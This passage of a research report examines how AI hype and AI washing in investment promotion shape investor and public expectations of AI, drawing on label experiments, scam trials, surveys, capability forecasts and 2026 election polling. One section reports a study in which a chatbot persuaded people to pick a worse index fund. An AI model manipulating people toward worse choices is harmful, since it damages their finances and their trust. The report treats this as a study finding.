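Wang and Liang also studied actual pledges after Kickstarter began to require AI disclosures in August 2023. Compared with other projects, those involving AI raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. Because Kickstarter did not choose at random which projects had to disclose, a wider turn against AI-made art at about the same time could explain some of the fall. The result also may not apply to investors, because Kickstarter backers usually receive a product, whereas someone who buys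 shares in an AI company may dislike AI art and still expect to make money.

### AI labels on financial advice

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla repeat a widely quoted figure that start-ups mentioning AI attract 15% to 50% more investment than others. The companies being compared may also differ in their products, staff and growth. To isolate the effect of the word "AI", researchers have to attach it to otherwise identical offers. Most who have done this in finance studied financial advice.

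*Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), a report by the Ontario Securities Commission, the province's markets regulator, describes the largest such trial. In two waves, the commission asked 7,771 Canadians to divide an imaginary $20,000 among shares, fixed-income investments and cash. Most first received a suggestion from a human adviser called "Alex", from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool called "Kai". Some suggestions suited the person's age, plans and attitude to risk, and others plainly did not.

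In the main analysis of 4,834 people, those advised by Kai strayed 3.5% less from the suggestion than those advised by Alex alone, and those advised by Alex with an AI tool strayed 8.9% less. Neither difference was statistically significant at the commission's p-value threshold of 0.0125, which it had set because it was making four comparisons. The second difference came closer, with a p-value of 0.037.

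Bad advice influenced how people invested. In the second wave, cautious investors who received no suggestion put 35% of their money in shares. Those given the reckless advice to put in 75% put in 45%. The commission found no sign that this influence depended on whether the adviser was human or AI.

These results are about how people treat AI advice, and only a third of the participants had used an AI application in the previous year. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) studied 285 American participants, three-quarters of whom used AI regularly or frequently. Each participant judged four pieces of advice on problems such as credit card debt or whether to keep a large holding in one share. The researchers wrote three versions of each recommendation, in the styles of an AI assistant, a financial planner and an online forum, and gave each version a true label, a false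 label or no label.

Compared with no label, an AI label made no significant difference to how clear or safe the advice seemed, how well it acknowledged risks, or how knowledgeable its source appeared. However, the study had so few participants that it could have missed an effect of up to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A label naming a human expert raised the source's perceived knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations. Style mattered more than labels for some judgements; participants rated advice written like a financial planner's 0.33 standard deviations higher for clarity, reasoning and fit than the same advice written like an AI assistant's.

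Besides labelling their trading tools as AI, sellers often claim that the tools are certified or proven. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) compared a human adviser with three AI advisers. One had no quality assurance, one was certified and one was formally verified, meaning that a mathematical proof showed its software met its specification. Participants entrusted an average of €51,673 to the unassured system, €54,454 to the certified one and €56,020 to the verified one, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

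The human adviser received an average of €59,696, about 10% more than the three AI advisers together. The reported p-value of 0.017 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that people prefer AI, would give about 0.03. The evidence that people prefer a human is therefore weaker than it first seems, and the much larger Ontario trial did not find that people followed a human's suggestions more than an AI's.

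Leffrang and Müller also examined AI labels in 2023 and, according to Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, found that people trusted software less when it had an AI label. Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that simply adding "AI" to an offer makes people invest more. But none of them included a promise of extraordinary returns, which promoters usually combine with the AI claim.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided an imaginary balance among eleven products. They then received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from AI and could revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios, and adding a short rationale had no detectable effect. The result shows that people act on AI advice, but it does not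 show that the AI label persuaded them, because both recommendations came from AI.

### Scams that use AI and offers that claim to contain it

Fraudsters can use AI to write better advertisements for investments that have nothing to do with AI. In another report, also called *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), the Ontario Securities Commission tested how much this helps them. It gave each of 2,010 Canadians an imaginary $10,000 to divide among six investments advertised on a simulated social media feed, three legitimate and three fraudulent. Part of each participant's payment depended on how the investments performed.

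One group saw conventional scams with spelling and formatting errors and put an average of $4,361 into them. Another group saw versions that the researchers had improved with cheap AI tools and put in $5,328, or 22% more. Dividing the money equally, regardless of content, would have put $5,000 into scams. Participants therefore avoided the conventional scams somewhat, but showed no ability to avoid the improved ones.

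The commission's main result, the 22% increase, combines three posts. For one, the researchers used AI to correct and polish the text of an offer for an exchange-traded fund. For another, they used it to generate a video promoting a cryptocurrency. Only the third claimed that an AI algorithm would do the trading. Because the increase could come entirely from better grammar and a convincing video, it does not measure the appeal of AI investments.

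Financial knowledge seemed to help less against the improved scams. Among people who saw the conventional scams, those who got all three knowledge questions right invested $1,174 less than those who got none right. Among people who saw the improved scams, the gap was $410. The commission warns that its subgroups are too small for firm conclusions, but the pattern makes sense if knowledgeable people had been relying partly on spelling mistakes to spot fraud.

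Chatbots can also be used to sell investments. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund increased correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade were significantly less effective. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it had been provided by a bank with an interest in the outcome.

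That experiment is evidence of what AI can do to investors, but it doesn't show what happens when sellers lie about AI. If anything, someone who learned its result might reasonably raise their estimate of AI's abilities.

### Warnings and investor education

The Ontario Securities Commission also tested two protections against the improved scams. One group read a post before seeing the feed. The post was presented as coming from a trusted source, and it showed an example of a scam and listed its warning signs. This technique is called inoculation because it first exposes people to a weak version of the deception. Another group saw the feed through a simulated browser plug-in that marked suspicious posts in yellow or red, with an estimated likelihood of fraud.

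| Group | Average amount put into scams | Change from improved scams with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Improved scams, no protection | $5,328 | |
| Improved scams, inoculation | $4,771 | −10% |
| Improved scams, browser warning | $3,682 | −31% |

Participants put more than a third of their money into scams even when every scam carried a warning. They had to invest all $10,000, so they could not keep their cash in response to a warning. The simulated plug-in also caught every scam, which a real one would not. The commission cites research by Pennycook and colleagues on an "implied truth effect", in which labelling some false posts makes people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. A plug-in that missed a well-written AI scam might therefore make that scam more convincing.

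Warnings can also discourage people from investing in legitimate offers. The researchers deliberately gave one legitimate post a yellow label. The amounts the commission reports for each colour imply that this post attracted about $1,060, less than the average scam in the same feed, while each unlabelled legitimate post attracted about $2,630. The posts advertised different investments, so the label may not explain the whole gap. Participants invested about as much in yellow-labelled posts as in red-labelled ones, which suggests they reacted more to the presence of a warning than to its level.

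It is unclear how long the effects of such lessons last. The commission summarises a 2021 US study in which educational videos reduced willingness to invest in fraudulent offers by 44%. The effect faded over six months, although a second lesson strengthened it. In another study, interactive training made people 5% to 15% better at telling scams from genuine messages, but the improvement had disappeared ten days later. Participants typically finished the Ontario experiment in under six minutes, so it did not test whether they would recognise a scam a week later.

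These lessons taught people general signs of investment fraud, such as guaranteed returns and pressure to act quickly, but not what AI can do. This helps investors reject an offer of guaranteed profits without judging whether an AI trading system is possible. But a person could learn the lesson perfectly and have the same expectations of AI as before. A more specific test would be to warn people about false AI claims and then see whether they also avoided a genuine robo-adviser.

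### Corrections and beliefs about AI in general

The closest evidence on corrections comes from *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment in which participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with help from an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and participants weren't told, they did worse than they would have done alone. When the researchers disclosed the AI's actual performance, participants' accuracy recovered. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew how good it was.

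People can therefore correct their reliance on a particular AI system when they receive accurate figures about it. This suggests that disclosure rules could help. Presto's investors, for example, could have used a figure for the share of orders that workers entered by hand. But the experiment measured only how well people used the adviser they were given, not what they concluded about AI in general.

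The other experiments also did not measure what participants expected of AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla told participants that an insurer's AI claim was false and asked them about the insurer. Wang and Liang led participants to suspect AI washing and asked them about the project and its creator. One or two more questions could have tested Elsayed's prediction of a wider loss of trust. The results are compatible with inflated, discounted or unchanged expectations of AI.

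### The missing experiment

The natural test would be to randomly assign people to read either a real promotion or a plain description of the same company. A third group could read a debunking. Everyone would forecast AI's abilities before reading, just afterwards and a month later. Each forecast would need a date and a measure, such as the share of 200 specified freelance jobs that the best AI system will complete to a professional standard by the end of next year. The researchers would take that measurement on the date to find out how wrong each group had been.

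The average forecasts might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Before | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 40% | 48% | 43% |
| Plain description | 40% | 42% | 41% |
| Debunking | 40% | 37% | 39% |

Forecasts rise by eight points in the promotion group. They also rise by two points in the plain-description group, perhaps because any text about AI makes readers think of its progress. Relative to the plain description, the promotion therefore raises forecasts by six points, and the debunking lowers them by five. A month later, both effects have shrunk to two points.

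If AI eventually completes 60% of the jobs, the promotion group's expectation error would have shrunk from −20 points to −12, so a misleading advertisement would have made its readers more accurate. The debunking group's error would have grown to −23 points, even though everything it read about the company was true. If AI completed only 30% of the jobs, the same changes in belief would have made the promotion group less accurate and the debunking group more accurate.

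The debunking needs careful wording and could be tested in two versions. One would say only that the company's AI did not exist, and the other would also give accurate test results for other AI systems. If only the first lowered forecasts, regulators and journalists could expose a fraud without making the public underrate AI simply by including such results. Detecting redirection and discounting would still require questions about the company's value and about accurate AI news.

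Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most of those above. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090 people per group.

If a quarter of the participants did not return after a month, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,450 per group, or 4,360 for three groups. Adjusting for each person's first forecast could roughly halve that number.

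Participants may also guess what the researchers want and adjust their answers. Paying them for accurate forecasts would discourage this, as would collecting the later forecasts in a survey that seems unrelated. Asking for a forecast at the start may make people read the promotion more critically, so some participants should not be asked for one then.

Measuring beliefs after a month also raises an ethical problem, because researchers would have to leave some participants uncorrected for that long, and a few might invest. Newsletter pitches reduce this risk because they withhold the name of the share, but researchers would still have to remove the subscription links.

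Even a clear experimental result would show only how one text affects people paid to read it. Outside the laboratory, many people delete promotional emails, while others see dozens of pitches over several years. If one promotion raised its readers' forecasts by six points and 5% of the public read it, the public's average forecast would rise by 0.3 points. Repeated exposure could increase the effect, or readers could stop responding after the first few pitches. Researchers could test this by varying the number of promotions each participant sees, but they would also need to know how many the public already sees.

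## Surveys of what investors and the public expect from AI

Surveys reach far more people than the experiments on AI claims did, and some cover AI itself rather than one company. But most pollsters ask how people feel about AI, and few ask about a specific ability, such as the length of the tasks it can complete. Someone who feels "concerned" about AI may think it is dangerously capable or too unreliable to trust, so the answer doesn't show whether that person's expectations are wrong.

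### What people think AI can do now

Americans increasingly know AI from using it. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Of these, 49% used chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. About a quarter used one every day.

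The Pew Research Center (2026) also asked, "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" About three in ten people named chatbots, and one in ten named robots or science fiction. Chatbots show little of what AI agents can do, because an agent works through a whole project by itself. The most common use of chatbots in the survey was searching for information, which search engines already did fairly well. A person could use a chatbot every week and see little of what has changed in AI since 2025.

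Users seem to find chatbots useful. Of all adults, 30% think chatbots help their productivity, equivalent to about three-fifths of the 49% who use them, and 5% think chatbots hurt it. Among people who never use a chatbot, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. Doubts about accuracy come closest to a judgement of what AI can do, but a respondent who calls chatbots inaccurate may mean that they get one answer in five wrong, or one in a hundred.

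### Forecasts by the public, experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel whose members forecast numbers and dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts that later events can prove wrong. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction. Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in one wave in August and September 2025.

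A later wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included two questions about software tasks. They used the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table gives the results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

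| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the horizon reaches 8 hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expected impact of AI by 2040, on a scale up to 10 (average) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Change in expected impact since summer 2025 | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

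The public's forecast for the end of the year proved too low within three weeks. On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, six minutes above the forecast. That shortfall is trivial so far, but later results can only widen it, because the forecast was for the longest horizon that any model reaches in 2026. The experts' median was only 18 minutes above METR's result.

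The forecasts for the eight-hour horizon differ much more, and the public's two medians imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to 3 hours by the end of 2026 means one doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes another 1.4 doublings, which the public expects to take until 2037, or roughly seven years per doubling. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single respondent holds this view. The experts' medians imply a milder slowdown.

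The table measures impact on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which rates credit cards 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 rated AI higher the second time, while the public's rating hardly changed. All three groups had lived through the same nine months of progress, so the public either noticed less of it or gave it less weight.

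Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its academic partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how quickly AI would progress. Even people who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore dispute the claims in newsletter pitches that it will be worth trillions.

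### How good a benchmark the experts are

A gap between public and expert expectations shows that the public is wrong only if the experts forecast well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. It also suggests that AI researchers might do better, because technical progress over many years has often been more regular than individual breakthroughs.

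Superforecasters are a useful check because they earned the title by forecasting accurately. For *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of forecasting on general questions, researchers recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public, the latter through Facebook and the survey site Prolific. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports an average squared error of 0.111 for the superforecasters and 0.145 for the public, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters expect AI to reach the eight-hour horizon nine years earlier than the public expects.

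The public's score of 0.145 is based on the median forecast for each question. With the mean, which gives more weight to extreme answers, the score worsens to 0.159. Similarly, when the public's median forecast about AI is too low, a minority may still expect far too much, and a promoter of AI shares can find enough buyers in that minority.

The institute's public group may not be typical either. In its survey, 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, but in Pew's February survey only 16% expected a positive effect on society. Part of the gap may exist because Pew also offered "equally positive and negative", which 31% chose, and "not sure", which 13% chose. Part may also come from the kind of people who agree to make AI forecasts for researchers. If they follow technology more closely than most, the wider public may expect even slower progress than the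 institute's figures suggest.

Some of the panel's questions are also easy to misread because they are about what the panel will later conclude rather than what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an early report after critics objected to how it presented one such question. The 2026 wave included another, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median midpoint estimate for when they would agree, if they do, was 2050. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but also expects colleagues to argue about it for a decade could answer 2050.

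Industry leaders expect much more from AI than other experts or the public do, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the panel's first results. Newsletter publishers like to quote these leaders, who have a financial interest in high expectations. That interest does not make them wrong, as the other experts have since raised their own forecasts.

### A measured yardstick: freelance projects

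*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents do freelance work, so its results can be compared with what people believe AI can do. It uses 240 computer-based projects, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis, mostly collected from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

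In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best agent's rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a rate of 41.3% in November 2026. For a set of 240 projects, the increase from 2.5% to 41.3% is an increase from 6 completed to about 99.

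The table follows an imaginary person who believes throughout that AI can complete 20% of such projects.

| Date | Belief | Measured rate | Expectation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 20% | 2.5% | +17.5 points |
| July 2026 | 20% | 15.8% | +4.2 points |
| November 2026 | 20% | 41.3% | −21.3 points |

This person's estimate of AI's performance did not change, but it was eight times the actual rate in October 2025 and only half of it in November 2026. Even someone who predicted in October 2025 that the rate would rise tenfold by November 2026, which would have sounded reckless, would have been 16 percentage points too low.

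An expectation can also be too high for a product and too low for AI in general at the same time. For example, a small company might advertise an "AI freelancer" in November 2026 that it says completes 30% of projects, when the software completes 3%. A shareholder who believes the advertisement might assume that 30% is about what AI can do. After learning the truth about the product, the shareholder could then conclude that AI in general is no better.

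| Belief about | Before the exposure | After the exposure | Measured rate | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's product | 30% | 3% | 3% | +27 points | 0 |
| The best AI available | 30% | 3% | 41.3% | −11.3 points | −38.3 points |

The shareholder underrated AI the whole time, and by much more after learning the truth about the product.

The index has limits as a measure of AI. It excludes physical work and projects that require talking to other people. Some of the rise by July came from a more favourable test setup, in which the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Human judges still grade the projects because an AI judge overstated two models' rates by a factor of two to three, too large an error for measuring the level of performance.

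No single percentage describes AI's abilities. Anthropic's new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result in mathematics, in 30 hours, yet Fable 5.2 failed most of the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that projects that take people longer are not generally harder for AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests of six models on tasks from Hong's employer, Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees. Someone who thought in November 2026 that AI could replace Epoch's staff was expecting too much, but might also have been unaware of what it could do in mathematics.

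In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, 12% thought the reverse, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were unsure. These beliefs can be at least partly checked. On the Remote Labor Index, models from American companies had the three highest rates in July. If respondents were thinking of the most capable models, three times as many named the wrong country as the right one, but they could have been thinking of other areas where China may lead, such as the use of AI in factories.

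### Which risks worry people

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026). A year earlier, 50% were more concerned. The 2026 survey alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the two-point rise could be due to chance.

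The rise in concern is much clearer over the longer term. In 2021, only 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Since then, ChatGPT has been released and AI shares have been heavily advertised. If the advertising made the public more enthusiastic, something else more than offset that effect. Americans are also more concerned than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew has surveyed.

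In the February survey, 71% of respondents expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected AI to make it more secure. Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. These questions do not measure how many people fear losing their jobs to AI or humans losing control of it. Someone may worry a lot about data privacy without ever having considered the dangers that Anthropic lists in its prospectus.

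Many experts share some of these worries. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 66.7% of the public and 68.4% of the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The two groups disagreed more about problem solving. Nearly three-quarters of the experts expected AI to make people better at it, compared with just under half of the public.

Pew also found that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. This is compatible with the public's forecasts being slower than the experts', because "too quickly" is a judgement about how much change society can absorb. A person can think that AI won't be able to do a day's programming until 2037 and still think that is too soon.

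Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots, but 48% of them expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

### What retail investors think of AI shares

Surveys of investors are mostly about prices. The fund manager Janus Henderson surveyed 1,000 affluent Americans in 2026. According to Portfolio Adviser's *Janus Henderson* (2026), 67% were concerned about an AI bubble or a market correction over the next year, while 61% expected AI to have a positive long-term effect on markets. The figures add up to 128%, so at least 28% of respondents must have held both views. The 67% figure also combines two fears. Corrections are fairly common, and someone can expect one without thinking AI shares are wildly overpriced.

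Many investors own shares they believe are in a bubble. In an early 2021 E*Trade survey, about three-quarters of retail investors thought the market was fully or somewhat in a bubble, and 61% were still optimistic about the market, according to Fortune (2021). In a Motley Fool survey carried by KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, 41% thought AI share prices reflected a speculative bubble, and most of those who already held AI shares planned to keep them or buy more. In Britain, the trading platform IG asked 1,200 retail investors which sectors would grow most over the next six months, and AI came top, according to Professional Paraplanner's *UK investors brush off bubble fears, backing AI as top growth sector* (2026).

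Professional investors had similar doubts. In November 2025, Bank of America surveyed 202 fund managers, and the share who thought companies were investing too much was 20 percentage points higher than the share who thought they were investing too little. Fortune (2025) attributes the result mainly to spending on AI, and notes that fund managers had not complained of overinvestment for two decades.

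These answers don't measure how capable the respondents think AI is. A person can believe that AI will soon do most office work and also that shares in AI companies are already overpriced. The internet changed commerce roughly as its enthusiasts had predicted, but most people who bought dot-com shares at the peak lost money.

An age group can be more optimistic than others about AI's effect on markets but less optimistic about its effect on society. Radar Tecnológico's *Nine in 10 Wall Street investors express concerns over AI investments*, apparently describing the Janus Henderson survey, reports that 31% of Millennials expected AI to have a "very positive" effect on market returns over five years, compared with 8% of Baby Boomers. In Pew's survey, however, people aged 30 to 49, a group that includes most Millennials, were slightly more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society.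 The samples differ, since one consists of affluent investors, but people may well expect to profit from AI even if they would rather not have it.

Investors can also be wrong about what they own. In *Investor Survey*, written for Janus Henderson, McNurney (2026) reports that many respondents believed they had little or no money in AI, but anyone with a fund that tracks the US stock market has substantial holdings in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. McNurney sees this as an opportunity for financial advisers, and most of these surveys come from firms that sell investments or advice. They also tend to reach affluent people or users of mainstream platforms, and provide little information about people who join WhatsApp groups to buy penny stocks.

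Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing investors' and non-investors' views on what AI can do, how fast it is improving or how dangerous it might become. The investor surveys above also include no figures linking people's expectations of AI to the newsletters, websites or videos they follow.

### Why readers of investment media would differ anyway

Such a survey would probably find that people who read a lot about AI shares expect more of AI than others do, if only because optimists have more reason to buy those shares and read about them.

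A hypothetical population of 1,000 people shows how large a gap this can produce. In it, 200 optimists believe AI can complete 60% of freelance projects, and the other 800 people believe it can complete 30%. Half of the optimists and 5% of the others subscribe to a stock newsletter, which does not change anyone's estimate.

| | Optimists (60%) | Others (30%) | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 100 | 40 | 51.4% |
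| Non-subscribers | 100 | 760 | 33.5% |

Subscribers' beliefs are 18 points higher on average than non-subscribers', although the newsletter has had no effect. Compared with the 41.3% measured in November 2026, subscribers overrate AI by about 10 points and non-subscribers underrate it by about 8. A journalist with only these averages could easily write that newsletters inflate expectations. Comparing optimistic subscribers with optimistic non-subscribers would show that this one does not, but a researcher can do that only with a record of what people believed before they subscribed.

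Experience with AI could create a similar gap. People who use AI at work see what it can do and may start reading about the companies that make it. In Pew's survey, men were more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%), to have heard a lot about AI and to expect it to benefit them personally. If more men than women subscribe to stock newsletters, subscribers will look more optimistic even if the newsletters don't affect their views. Researchers can adjust for sex, age and use of AI, but not for enthusiasm about AI unless they measured it.

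Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose a newsletter raises its readers' expectations by five points but attracts many people who fear losing their jobs and initially doubt that AI is much good. Subscribers might then have the same average belief as everyone else, and researchers surveying both groups would wrongly conclude that the newsletter had no effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys the same people again months later, so it could ask which investment newsletters and channels they had started following since the first survey. It could then compare those who had started following some with people who had made the same initial forecasts but followed none. This would remove much, but not all, of the problem. If an impressive new model prompts someone both to raise their forecast and to subscribe to a newsletter about AI shares, the newsletter will seem to have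 caused the higher forecast, even though the forecast rose first.

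## Whether investment promotion changes AI's place on the political agenda

Policy salience is the attention and priority that voters, the media and officials give an issue. An issue can have low salience even if most people have an opinion on it, because they may care more about other things. Promotion could therefore change what the public believes about AI without affecting elections or legislation.

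Investment promotion might affect the politics of AI in three ways. Advertisements could make AI seem so powerful that people want the government to control it. Exposed frauds could make warnings about AI's dangers sound like more sales talk, which would weaken support for regulation. And people who own AI shares might vote against restrictions on AI companies because they could lose money. These effects could offset one another, so a poll could show no change in support for regulation even if all three were real.

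### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Few Americans decided how to vote in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 because of AI. AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran were voters' top priorities.

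Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, mattered more. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor, though not the most crucial issue. This result is compatible with Cygnal's 1% if Cygnal made voters choose among issues, as it apparently did. A voter who expects a data centre to raise her electricity bill might name the cost of living as her main concern and still count the data centre as a major factor.

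Voters in 41 places also decided local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won in 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. These places are not typical of the country, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people are already arguing about a project, but polls found broad opposition elsewhere too. A poll cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) found that 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community, and in the CBS News exit polls most Republicans opposed one near them.

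The reasons people gave had little to do with investments. Mills reports concerns about electricity bills, water use and the environment. Members of Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, pointed to distrust of technology companies and to AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other risks. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, said voters were angry because they felt the world was slipping out of their control. Nobody mentioned misleading share offers, but political professionals may never have asked voters about them.

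Many people want the government to act on AI even though they don't base their vote on it. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A promotion that increased support for regulation might therefore have no effect on an election.

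Investment promotion could still affect officials, who sometimes respond to an issue before it decides votes. Mamo noted that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance, but he had not seen the governors' internal polls.

### Does making AI seem powerful increase demand for regulation?

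The best evidence on how messages about AI change people's concerns comes from an experiment with news headlines. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested critics' common complaint that warnings that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe draw attention away from harms it already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

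Hoes and Gilardi ran three online studies between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

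The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed participants' ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability, corrected for testing many hypotheses, of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
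| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

There was little sign that existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms. Only one of the seven ratings of immediate harms fell, and the larger third study did not reproduce the fall. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, argues that concern about one danger of AI usually adds to concern about others.

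That argument works better for individuals than for governments. A participant can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on human extinction has less time for biased hiring software. Hoes was also cautious about the result, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

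The same data could help test the effect of promotion. Participants in the second study also rated AI's power and their support for AI policies. Comparing those who had read about AI's benefits with those who had read nothing would show whether praise of AI makes people see it as more powerful and whether it changes how much regulation they want. Hoes and Gilardi do not report this comparison in their article, but they have published the data. Participants read news headlines, which are milder than a long sales letter, so the comparison would give only a first indication of how newsletters affect readers.

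Newsletter pitches are unlikely to have the same effect as the existential-risk headlines, because the ones examined earlier never mention loss of control. Several predict mass unemployment, so they could more plausibly increase demand for regulation by making readers fear for their jobs. Even so, if 5% of the public read a pitch that raised readers' ratings as much as the headlines did in the first study, the average rating across the public would rise by only 0.014 points on a five-point scale, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

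### Exposed frauds and the credibility of warnings

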